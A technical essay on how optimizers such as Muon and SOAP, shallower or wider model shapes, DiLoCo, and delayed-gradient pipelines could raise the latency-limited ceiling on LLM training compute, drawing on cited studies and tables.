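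Yang You and colleagues proposed LARS in 2017 and LAMB in 2019. LARS adds a layer-by-layer adjustment to gradient descent with momentum, and LAMB adds a similar one to Adam. *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes* (2020) explains that LAMB first calculates Adam's update for a layer, then rescales it using a function of the size of the layer's weights. If that function is the size itself, every layer changes by the same fraction per step.

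According to *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), the LAMB optimizer cut the training time of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, from three days to 76 minutes. The faster run used batches of more than 32,000 passages.

*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) then showed that older optimizers could match LARS and LAMB. On an image-recognition benchmark with batches of 32,768 images, Nesterov momentum, a standard variant of gradient descent, reached the same median accuracy as LARS in the same 2,512 steps. On BERT with batches of 32,768, Adam scored 91.58 on a question-answering test and LAMB scored 91.48. With batches of 65,536, Adam scored 90.46 after only 7,818 steps.

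Nado and colleagues found that the earlier comparison had used a version of Adam without one of its standard corrections, and a learning-rate schedule with an accidental jump. They also had to tune many details to match LARS, including the shape of the warm-up. Their result makes any large-batch comparison doubtful unless the older method was tuned as carefully as the new one, though it doesn't rule out better optimizers.

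### K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each update divides the first by the square root of the second. This adjusts the step for each weight separately, without accounting for how the weights in a matrix affect each other.

A complete description of the curvature would need an entry for every pair of weights, or about 4.5e15 entries for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates it with two small matrices per layer. The first, A, is the running average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input. The second, S, is the running average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. With G as the gradient of the weights W and η as the learning rate, the update is

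W ← W − η × S⁻¹ G A⁻¹.

Shampoo gets its two matrices from the weight gradient alone. It keeps L, a running average of GGᵀ, and R, a running average of GᵀG, and then applies

W ← W − η × L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam:

1. Update L and R as in Shampoo and find their eigenvectors, Q_L and Q_R.
2. Rotate the gradient into the directions they define: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R.
3. Apply Adam to G′, which gives an update N.
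4. Rotate the update back, to Q_L N Q_Rᵀ, and subtract it from the weights, multiplied by the learning rate.

Muon keeps only M, a running average of the gradient:

1. Update M with the new gradient, and divide it by its overall size to get X.
2. Calculate A = XXᵀ, then B = bA + cA², and replace X with aX + BX, where a, b and c are fixed numbers.
3. Repeat the previous step, usually until it has run five times.
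4. Subtract X from the weights, multiplied by the learning rate and a factor for the matrix's shape.

The repeated calculation is a Newton-Schulz iteration. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. The iteration pushes all of these values towards 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. If M had singular values of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent would move 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, whereas Muon would move about equally far in both.

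Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) show in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo and Muon would make the same update if neither kept running averages. However, Muon needs much less memory than SOAP, a variant of Shampoo. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that, for a model with 760 million parameters, SOAP stores 4.5 times as much optimizer data as AdamW, while Muon stores half as much as AdamW.

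### Savings at the same batch size

Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares Muon with AdamW on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon reached the same loss with 10 to 15% fewer tokens, and therefore 10 to 15% fewer steps at the same batch size. The advantage stayed constant or grew as the batches got larger.

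*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers more thoroughly, tuning each one separately on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. Tuning mattered as much as it had in the LAMB dispute. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

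Wen and colleagues found that no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, measured in tokens. The speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. By contrast, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) recounts an earlier claim that Muon is up to twice as efficient as AdamW.

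These results are evidence against large savings at ordinary batch sizes, but they provide little evidence about very large batches, because Wen and colleagues used whichever batch size gave the best loss. They also think batch size explains most of their disagreement with another benchmark, in which two variants of AdamW beat Muon. The most extensive tests in that benchmark used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Their explanation fits the quadratic model, in which stronger preconditioning helps more when there is less noise.

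Dang and colleagues found that the ranking can change with batch size even among the newer methods. They retuned five optimizers at each batch size and trained on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of up to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo's loss was 0.021 lower. Muon was slightly better than Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and slightly worse at 2 million.

### Savings from larger batches

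In the largest of these tests, Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They compared AdamW at a batch size of 25 million tokens with Muon at one, two and three times that size. The scores are percentages, and the step counts exclude the short phase in which the larger batches ramped up.

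| Optimizer and batch | Steps | MMLU (general knowledge) | MMLU-Pro (harder) | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 25 million | 120,000 | 73.4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Muon, 25 million | 120,000 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Muon, 50 million | 60,000 | 74.8 | 56.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
| Muon, 75 million | 40,000 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

Muon roughly matched AdamW with a third of the steps, though tripling the batch removed some of its advantage on the harder test. On a larger model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million.

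These batches are far larger than the critical batch size of about 13 million tokens that the formula from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* gives for training on 3 trillion tokens. The model's sparsity explains part of the difference, since each of its 128 experts receives only about 3.5 million tokens from a batch of 75 million. But Khona and colleagues argue that the parts every token passes through determine how large a batch the model tolerates.

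Limited tuning weakens the comparison with AdamW. When the batch was doubled to 50 million tokens, AdamW did not benefit as Muon had, but only its learning rate was adjusted. In tests by Dang and colleagues, the best rule for adjusting AdamW on a language model also shortened its memory of past squared gradients as the batch grew. Better tuning might therefore let AdamW use some of the same larger batches.

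A small-scale experiment supports a similar factor of three. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million parameters to a fixed loss and counted the steps. With AdamW, increasing the batch size beyond about 4 million tokens saved few additional steps. With Muon and SOAP, larger batches kept reducing the number of steps up to about 12 million tokens, though by less each time.

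They also increased the batch size until further increases saved no steps. At these batch sizes, Muon needed about 860 steps and SOAP 292 to reach a somewhat lower loss. SOAP's run used about 70 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule prescribes 3 billion for a model of this size. Few developers could train on that much extra data just to save time.

A third method, full Gauss-Newton, uses curvature information across the whole model and took only 54 steps. A version that uses curvature only within each layer took 78. But both methods find each update by running Muon many times on a simplified copy of the loss. With batches of 240 million tokens, one Gauss-Newton step contains about 1,800 Muon steps in sequence, so the 54 steps contain around 100,000. In its present form, the method would make a latency-limited run slower, and Abreu and colleagues present it as a target for optimizers that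 need less computation.

### What a better update costs in time

Each of Muon's five iterations contains three matrix multiplications. Every multiplication needs the result of the previous one, so all 15 must run in sequence. At Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 9 microseconds per multiplication, they add 0.135 milliseconds to a minimum step time of 3.6 milliseconds, or just under 4%.

The number of layers doesn't affect this added time, because different chips can process different layers at the same time, as they do in Nvidia's software. Most of the work can also overlap with the backward pass, but the first layer's update has to happen between the backward pass and the next forward pass.

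Khona and colleagues ran 16 iterations instead of five. These require 48 sequential multiplications, which take 0.43 milliseconds and lengthen the minimum step by 12%. If the batch size stayed the same, Muon's 10 to 15% reduction in steps would then save almost no time.

SOAP would probably add more latency. Khona and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model diverged when SOAP updated its eigenvectors only occasionally and from old gradients. They had to update the eigenvectors at every step with a QR decomposition, which in its textbook form works through a matrix column by column. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* reports that, on today's hardware, a training step for a 760-million-parameter model takes 2.3 times as long with SOAP as with AdamW, and 1.15 times as long with Muon as with AdamW.

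The 9-microsecond figure also assumes enough chips to make the arithmetic negligible, which is harder for Muon than for the rest of the step. For a square matrix, Muon's arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of rows and doesn't depend on the batch size. With 4,096 rows and a batch of 4 million tokens, it adds about 0.5% to the arithmetic of a step. In the 440-trillion-parameter model at the ceiling, each matrix would have nearly 1.5 million rows, and Muon would need almost twice as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes together. On the calculated cluster of 3 billion H100s, Muon's arithmetic would take nearly 7 milliseconds instead of 0.135.

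A developer could avoid most of this by cutting each matrix into blocks and applying Muon to each block separately. A ten-by-ten grid of blocks would reduce the arithmetic tenfold. Khona and colleagues used a simple form of blocking when they compared Muon with SOAP, but their results don't show how small the blocks can be before Muon loses its advantage.

### The effect on the ceiling

If an optimizer can use batches k times as large without wasting tokens, the compute ceiling rises by a factor of k². If it instead needs only 1/k as many tokens at the same batch size, the run processes no more tokens but learns as much as AdamW would from k times as many. Its equivalent AdamW compute therefore also rises by a factor of k².

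The table applies this to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2.3e31 FLOP. It includes Muon's extra delays but not its extra arithmetic.

| Reduction in steps | Ceiling with no added delay (FLOP) | With 15 extra multiplications | With 48 extra multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times, same batch | 3.0e31 | 2.8e31 | 2.4e31 |
| 2 times, doubled batch | 9.2e31 | 8.5e31 | 7.3e31 |
| 3 times, tripled batch | 2.1e32 | 1.9e32 | 1.7e32 |

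The evidence for a factor of two is fairly good, because Muon matched or beat AdamW with a doubled batch on both of Nvidia's large models. The evidence for a factor of three comes from one large run and one set of small models, and well-tuned AdamW might achieve part of either factor. It is also unclear whether the factor would stay the same in much larger runs, because Khona and colleagues did not measure how the largest usable batch grows with scale. A run at the ceiling with a tripled batch would need more data than Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2030.

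## Shallower and wider models

A shallower model shortens each training step, rather than reducing the number of steps as an optimizer such as Muon does. Halving the number of layers allows twice as many steps in three months, which quadruples the ceiling on training compute at a fixed batch size. Going from 100 layers to 50 would cut the minimum step time from 3.6 to 1.8 milliseconds and raise the ceiling from 2.3e31 to 9.3e31 FLOP.

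A shallower model needs wider layers to keep the same number of parameters. A transformer has about 12 × m² × L parameters, where L is the number of layers and m is the width, meaning the length of each token's list of numbers. Halving the depth therefore requires layers about 1.4 times as wide. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that shallower, wider models could raise their limits on training compute by many orders of magnitude, but they found little research on how much worse such models would be.

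### The depth rule and the models it describes

Most of the estimates rely on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's depth curve, L = 0.088 × N^0.27. It explains 94.7% of the variation in layer counts among the Chinchilla study's models, but this shows only that Hoffmann and colleagues chose depths consistently. Their scaling law doesn't predict how a model of a given size would do with more or fewer layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concede that the curve might be only a rule of thumb. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, were also unsure whether the Chinchilla team had compared different depths before choosing these.

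Other developers have made similar choices. The table compares the curve with published layer counts. The counts for Meta's Llama models come from *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Layers from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 | 75 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 75 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 120 |
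| PaLM | 540 billion | 118 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | 61 | 137, or 63 from the parameters used per token |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, 32 billion per token | 61 | 153, or 60 from the parameters used per token |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, and they have less than half the layers that the curve gives for their total size. They match the curve almost exactly if N counts only the parameters that each token uses. If that pattern continued, a sparsity factor of 16 would halve the depth of a model with a given total size. But developers chose these depths too, and a developer might prefer a shallow model because it answers users faster.

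### Experiments on shape

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a model's shape made little difference to its loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Under their scaling law, reducing loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. The best width was around 100 times the number of layers, and many developers have kept to that ratio since.

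In a theoretical analysis, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) measured a network's capacity by how strongly its output can relate different parts of the input. They found that extra layers add capacity much faster than extra width does, but only up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Their experiments on networks of 6 to 48 layers showed the same pattern. They projected that a model with a trillion parameters should have a width of about 30,000, which implies 93 layers, well below the 153 on the Chinchilla curve.

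Training loss may not capture every effect of depth. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay et al., 2021) found that a model's shape mattered more after fine-tuning on specific tasks. Its redesigned models, mostly deeper and narrower, had half the parameters of the standard T5-base model, trained 40% faster and performed as well. A developer at the latency wall would instead make models shallower and wider.

Later results disagree, in large part because deep models are harder to train well. The best learning rate and starting weights change as layers are added, so a deep model that uses a shallow model's settings is at a disadvantage. Dey and colleagues corrected for this with CompleteP, a method that divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers and adjusts the learning rates and other settings to match. With CompleteP, settings tuned on a 2-layer model still worked at 128 layers.

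Dey and colleagues then compared model shapes at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter. At all three sizes, the best width was less than about 60 times the depth, and even a width-to-depth ratio of 10 was close to the best. At 1.5 billion parameters, a ratio below 60 means more than 32 layers, compared with 26 on the Chinchilla curve. CompleteP used 11.8% less compute than an earlier method at the best shape, and 34.4% less for a model with 179 layers. Older experiments had therefore understated how well deep models can perform. Dey and colleagues think this explains why the Gemstones study (McLeish and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of up to 2 billion parameters in many shapes, favoured shallow ones.

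*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026), which argues for much wider models, may have the same problem. Fahim and Karim trained 30 models of 17 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the best depth grows only as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32. These exponents are hard to combine with the rest of the latency calculation. The number of parameters is proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so the exponents imply that the best model size grows as C^0.80, whereas under the Chinchilla rule it grows as C^0.5.

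In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They trained models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew with the parameter count N as N^0.46, faster than the width. Their best model with 50 million parameters had 40 layers, about four times as many as the Chinchilla curve gives. But the models were tiny and read text one byte at a time, and models of equal size did not always use equal compute. Sun and colleagues don't offer their result as a rule for large models.

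*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot show that a fixed ratio of width to depth makes the best use of compute. The practical rules nearly agree for models of today's size, but they diverge widely at the size of the ceiling:

| Rule for the best depth | Layers at 70 billion parameters | Layers at 440 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, logarithmic growth | 73 | 145 |
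| Chinchilla curve, N^0.27 | 75 | 790 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, width 100 times the depth | 84 | 1,540 |
| Liu and Gore, width 64 times the depth | 112 | 2,080 |

### The price of a shallower model

The last row comes from Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, who also provide a way to put a price on shallowness. They split the loss into separate terms for data, width and depth, and fitted it to 235 training runs from the Chinchilla study:

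loss = 1.785 + 1084/D^(1/3) + 381/m + 2.98/L.

Here D is the number of training tokens, and 1.785 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. For a given number of parameters, the loss is lowest when the width is about 64 times the depth. At that ratio, the width term is twice the depth term.

Halving the depth from the optimum doubles the depth term, while the extra width shrinks the width term by 29%. Together the two terms grow by 14%. In a run that divides its compute well, they make up half of the reducible loss, which therefore rises by 7%. Because reducible loss falls only with the sixth root of compute, making up the 7% takes about 1.5 times the compute. A model with a quarter of the optimal depth has a 33% higher reducible loss and needs about 5.6 times the compute. Liu and Gore describe the optimum as slightly flatter than this. They put the increase in loss at under 5% for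 ratios of width to depth between 20 and 180, although their coefficients give about 7% at both ends.

Accepting a factor of 1.5 for a fourfold higher ceiling is a less favorable trade than it looks, because the larger model would itself work best with more layers. Each halving of the depth therefore leaves the model further from its best shape. The following calculation, which is not in any of the papers, combines the loss formula with the latency limit. It varies only the depth and keeps batches of 4 million tokens, a run of three months, 9 microseconds per multiplication and 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows the compute that a run with the best shape and the best ratio of tokens to parameters would need to reach the same loss.

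| Layers | Tokens | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute needed with the best shape (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8e16 | 9.3e31 | 2e26 |
| 100 | 8.8e15 | 2.3e31 | 8e27 |
| 200 | 4.4e15 | 5.8e30 | 1.2e29 |
| 500 | 1.8e15 | 9.3e29 | 4.9e29 |
| 970 | 9.1e14 | 2.5e29 | 2.4e29 |

The 970-layer model has the best shape for its size. Cutting it to about 500 layers and widening it doubles the value of the run. As the depth falls further, the run uses more compute but produces a worse model. At 100 layers, the depth usually assumed for the ceiling, the depth term accounts for more than 80% of the reducible loss, and a run of 2.3e31 FLOP does no better than a run of 8e27 FLOP with a better-shaped model.

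These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The runs that Liu and Gore used to check how loss falls with compute went up to about 6e21 FLOP, whereas the runs in the table use roughly 40 million to 16 billion times as much. The differences in loss are also small, only about 1% between the models with 100 and 500 layers. And the formula seems to overestimate the loss of very shallow models. It predicts a gap of roughly 10% between the 6-layer and 48-layer models that Kaplan and colleagues compared, but the actual gap was 3%. But when Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, a family of open models, they got a depth coefficient of 7.26 instead of 2.98, which would make the predicted loss of shallow models even higher.

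The formula also casts doubt on the result from *The Depth Delusion*. It predicts losses within 0.01 of each other for Fahim and Karim's two models with about 7 billion parameters, so the measured gap of 0.12 may come from how they trained the deeper model.

Whether developers can usefully train shallower models depends mostly on how the need for depth grows. If it grows logarithmically, as Levine and colleagues argue, 100 layers is only moderately shallow for a model at the ceiling, and most of the 2.3e31 FLOP would be useful. If the loss keeps a term inversely proportional to the number of layers, developers could not give up much depth without wasting most of their compute.

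### Layers that do similar work

Much evidence suggests that trained models use their depth poorly. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the layers of open models, retrained them briefly and saw little change on question-answering tests. Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less than those in the first half. Deeper models seemed to spread the same calculation over more layers, and the study found no sign that they use the additional layers to combine intermediate results on problems with several steps.

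Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer rotates the vector that represents a token. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the middle layers all rotated it by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer rotated it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which counts against the idea that layers move the vector along a smooth path in small steps.

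Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers act like an ensemble, in which each layer estimates the same thing and the estimates are averaged. If each of L layers contributes an independent error proportional to 1/L, the errors partly cancel and their sum is proportional to 1/√L. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so these errors add a loss proportional to 1/L. Their fit to the Chinchilla data gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the predicted exponent of 1.

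Experiments on small artificial networks supported the explanation. Liu and colleagues trained networks of L = 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the layers of the 128-layer network were unrelated to each other, loss fell as 1/L. When they were identical, so that the network followed a smooth path, loss could fall as fast as 1/L³ after enough training. Liu and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same results. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) examines why the layers become so similar.

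Averaging would explain why pruning works so well, and why its success doesn't show that developers could train without the extra layers. Removing half the members of an ensemble leaves a usable average with a larger error. By Liu and Gore's formula, removing 40 of Chinchilla's 80 layers would raise its loss by 0.037, or 2%. That increase might not show up on a question-answering test, but it equals the difference in loss between Chinchilla and a well-shaped model trained with a third of the compute.

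Pruning also doesn't shorten training, because the full model has already gone through every training step at its original depth. The remaining layers learned their weights while the removed layers were still in place. To show that the extra layers are unnecessary for training, a developer would have to train the shallow model from the start and reach the same loss with the same compute.

### Problems that need depth

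Some problems seem to require many steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Under a widely believed conjecture, this excludes tasks such as working out the result of an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. Making the layers wider doesn't help unless the width grows impractically fast with the length of the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes more generally that extra parallel computation cannot replace sequential computation for problems like these.

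This argument sets a minimum depth, but probably a low one. A model can combine 1,024 shuffles in pairs, then combine the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 10 rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one round. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve this kind of problem and decide whether two points in a network are connected. Depth that grows this slowly would hardly affect the latency wall.

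Other problems may need depth that grows much faster, but a model can also write out intermediate results and read them back in, so that each new token runs the calculation through all the layers again. Training on text that already contains these steps is fast because the model processes all the tokens at once, although generating such text is slow. The expressivity results are therefore little help in deciding whether a large model should have 50 layers or 500. That depends on how depth affects loss on ordinary text, which only training experiments can measure.

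### Shorter chains with the same number of layers

Developers can also keep their layers and rearrange the work inside them. In a standard layer, the feed-forward network starts only after attention finishes, so the layer performs four large matrix multiplications in a row. If both parts start from the same input, the chips can merge the first multiplication of each and then the second of each, leaving two in a row. GPT-J and Google's PaLM used this parallel layout. Google reported that it made training about 15% faster. It slightly reduced quality at 8 billion parameters but not at 62 billion.

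Erdil and Schneider-Joseph already assume the parallel layout, so using it doesn't raise their ceiling. Suppose that comparing tokens with each other adds 4.5 microseconds per layer in each direction, with no exchange between chips because each handles its own share of attention. A standard layer then takes 40.5 microseconds in each direction and a parallel one takes 22.5. The ceiling is 4.5e30 FLOP for a standard transformer and 1.5e31 FLOP for a parallel one, about three times as high.

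*Ladder-Residual* (2025) loosens the order further by starting each attention or feed-forward part from the result available before the part just below it has finished. Chips can then exchange one part's results while they calculate the next. The design was meant for faster inference, but models with 1 and 3 billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as standard ones. At the latency wall, where chips are plentiful, neighbouring parts could run at the same time on different chips. This would halve the chain of a standard transformer, as the parallel layout does. Using both might cut the chain to about a quarter of its standard length, but the model might then lose some of the benefit of its depth.

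If layers work as an ensemble, that loss could be small, since members of an ensemble don't depend on each other's outputs. Dey and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks built from parallel sub-networks did well without great depth. No one has yet shown that a large language model would learn as well with most of its layers side by side. A different approach keeps the layers in order but solves for them in parallel.

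Splitting a model into parallel tracks removes exchanges between chips, but not multiplications. In 2025, Apple described such a model, made of several narrower transformers that run separately for a few layers before combining their results. Combining them once every four layers cuts the number of exchanges over those layers from eight to one. If each multiplication and each exchange takes 4.5 microseconds, the time per layer in one direction drops from 18 microseconds to about 10, and the ceiling rises to 7e31 FLOP.

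To save that time, each track would have to run on a single chip, with its weights in the chip's fast internal memory. An H100 can hold about 60 million parameters there, and one layer of the 440-trillion-parameter model has 4.4 trillion, so the model would need more than 70,000 tracks. Each track would be narrower than Chinchilla, and the tracks could share information only every fourth layer.

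## Training methods that loosen the order of steps and layers

The latency ceiling assumes that each layer waits for the one before it and each step waits for the weights from the previous step. Some training methods relax this order to process more tokens or layers in the same time, which could raise the ceiling. Others only reduce how often chips exchange results, which helps on slow networks but does not shorten the chain of multiplications.

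### Local updates

Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023 for groups of chips with slow connections between them. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. M groups of chips, called replicas, start with the same weights. Each gets an equal share of every batch.
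2. Each replica trains on its own for H steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The average of these differences over all replicas is the outer gradient.
4. A second optimizer, gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, treats the outer gradient like a normal gradient and applies it to the starting weights.
5. All replicas receive the result and begin the next H steps.

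Charles and colleagues mostly used H = 30, so the replicas communicated once every 30 steps. At that rate, the 110 milliseconds for an exchange around a national fibre ring would add an average of less than 4 milliseconds per step. DiLoCo also needs much less bandwidth. In their simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary data parallelism needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second between sites for the chips to spend half their time computing, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 2 gigabits per second.

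None of this shortens the chain of sequential steps inside each replica, so DiLoCo can raise the ceiling on training compute only if its replicas together can make good use of more tokens per step than ordinary training can.

Charles and colleagues tuned models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters separately for each method, at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted formulas for the best settings and used the predicted settings to train larger models. The table gives each method's loss at 10 billion parameters and its best batch size according to the formula. The last column, which is not in their paper, applies the same factor to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's ceiling.

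| Method | Loss | Best batch, compared with ordinary training | Ceiling if the factor held (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.090 | 1 | 2.3e31 |
| DiLoCo, one replica | 2.086 | 2.1 | 1.0e32 |
| DiLoCo, two replicas | 2.086 | 3.2 | 2.4e32 |
| DiLoCo, four replicas | 2.096 | 4.6 | 4.9e32 |

With a single replica, DiLoCo has no communication between replicas to reduce and is simply a different optimizer, AdamW with an extra momentum step every 30 steps. It still outperformed ordinary training at every model size tested. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size made ordinary training much worse but hardly affected DiLoCo with one replica.

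More replicas allow larger batches but eventually raise the loss, though this penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Making up the 1.1% would take about 26% more compute, according to the power law that Charles and colleagues fitted to the loss.

The best batch size also grew faster with DiLoCo, as N^0.479 with two replicas and N^0.281 for ordinary training. If depth grows as N^0.27, the formula for unequal growth rates gives a ceiling of about 3e33 FLOP for DiLoCo and 3e31 for ordinary training. These ceilings extrapolate from fits on models below 3 billion parameters to models with quadrillions. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo only with AdamW. Muon allows batches two to three times as large as AdamW's, and its gain may overlap with DiLoCo's.

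Developers have since trained much larger models with infrequent exchanges. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. Participants compressed what they sent more than 146-fold, and the model was competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale. These runs are good evidence that large models tolerate infrequent exchanges, but they are more relevant to bandwidth than to the number of serial steps.

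### Replicas that do not wait for each other

In standard DiLoCo, one slow or broken replica holds up all the others at the next exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one fragment per step in the background. A central program merges the fragments from whichever replicas have sent them and returns the result.

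In one experiment, a 5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens under simulated failures of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With eight replicas, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Average scores on text tests were 69.8 and 69.7, respectively.

The compute that a latency-limited run can reach scales with the square of the share of time spent on useful work, so raising that share from 58% to 88% would increase the compute by a factor of 2.3. The calculated ceiling assumes no failures, so this gain would recover only part of what real clusters lose. If each chip failed once per year, a run using the 3 billion chips at the ceiling would have a failure about every 10 milliseconds, or every three steps.

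Merging replicas' work too soon can hurt the model. On a mix of faster and slower chips, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text tests when the central program waited for all eight replicas, but 51.4 when it merged each replica's work as soon as it arrived. Adding a short waiting period, which fitted into time the network would otherwise have spent idle, raised the score to 55.3.

### Gradients that arrive late

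An ordinary pipeline drains at the end of each step because the next batch needs the updated weights, though zero-bubble schedules fill the gaps with other work. An asynchronous pipeline starts the next batch immediately and applies each gradient when it arrives. By then the weights have changed, so the gradient is stale.

In PipeDream, the original method of this kind, every stage updates its weights after each backward pass. The delay grows with the number of stages, which *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) notes can reach tens or hundreds in large runs. A later version, PipeDream-2BW, keeps the delay at one step for every stage:

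w(t+1) = w(t) − u(g(t−1)),

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t−1) for the gradient from the step before, and u for the optimizer's update.

Using gradients that are one step old loosens the serial chain between steps. The weights for step t+1 depend on a gradient that the chips began to calculate at step t−1, so two batches can go through the layers at the same time and twice as many steps fit into the run. If the stale gradients do no harm, the ceiling on training compute rises fourfold, to 9e31 FLOP. A delay of k steps would raise it by a factor of (k + 1)².

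In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from delaying gradients by one step. They trained 360-million-parameter models with and without the delay, using the same settings.

| Optimizer | Loss without delay | Loss with delay | Loss with delay and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
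| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

Muon's uncorrected loss is equivalent to wasting about a tenth of the compute, and AdamW's to wasting seven-eighths, according to the power law from the DiLoCo study. This comparison is rough because that study used different data. Zmushko and colleagues found that higher momentum made all the optimizers they tested more robust, probably because each update then depends less on the newest gradient.

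The correction uses the fact that a late gradient shows what the previous update should have been. It adds the difference between that update and the one the optimizer actually made:

w(t+1) = w(t) − 2u(g(t−1)) + u(g(t−2)).

In their largest test, Zmushko and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 200 billion tokens with Muon. The loss was 1.906 without delay, 1.911 with delay, and 1.906 with delay and the correction. On a smaller model, the increase in loss from delay did not grow between 50 billion and 200 billion tokens.

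Longer delays are harder to tolerate. With the original PipeDream and 16 stages, even the best combination of Muon, high momentum and the correction left the loss more than 0.03 above that of synchronous training. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model did better than its synchronous baseline, but Zmushko and colleagues point out that the same method's loss was more than 0.2 above that of synchronous training with 16 stages. Experiments therefore give some support for a fourfold higher ceiling, but not for the gains from delays of ten steps or more.

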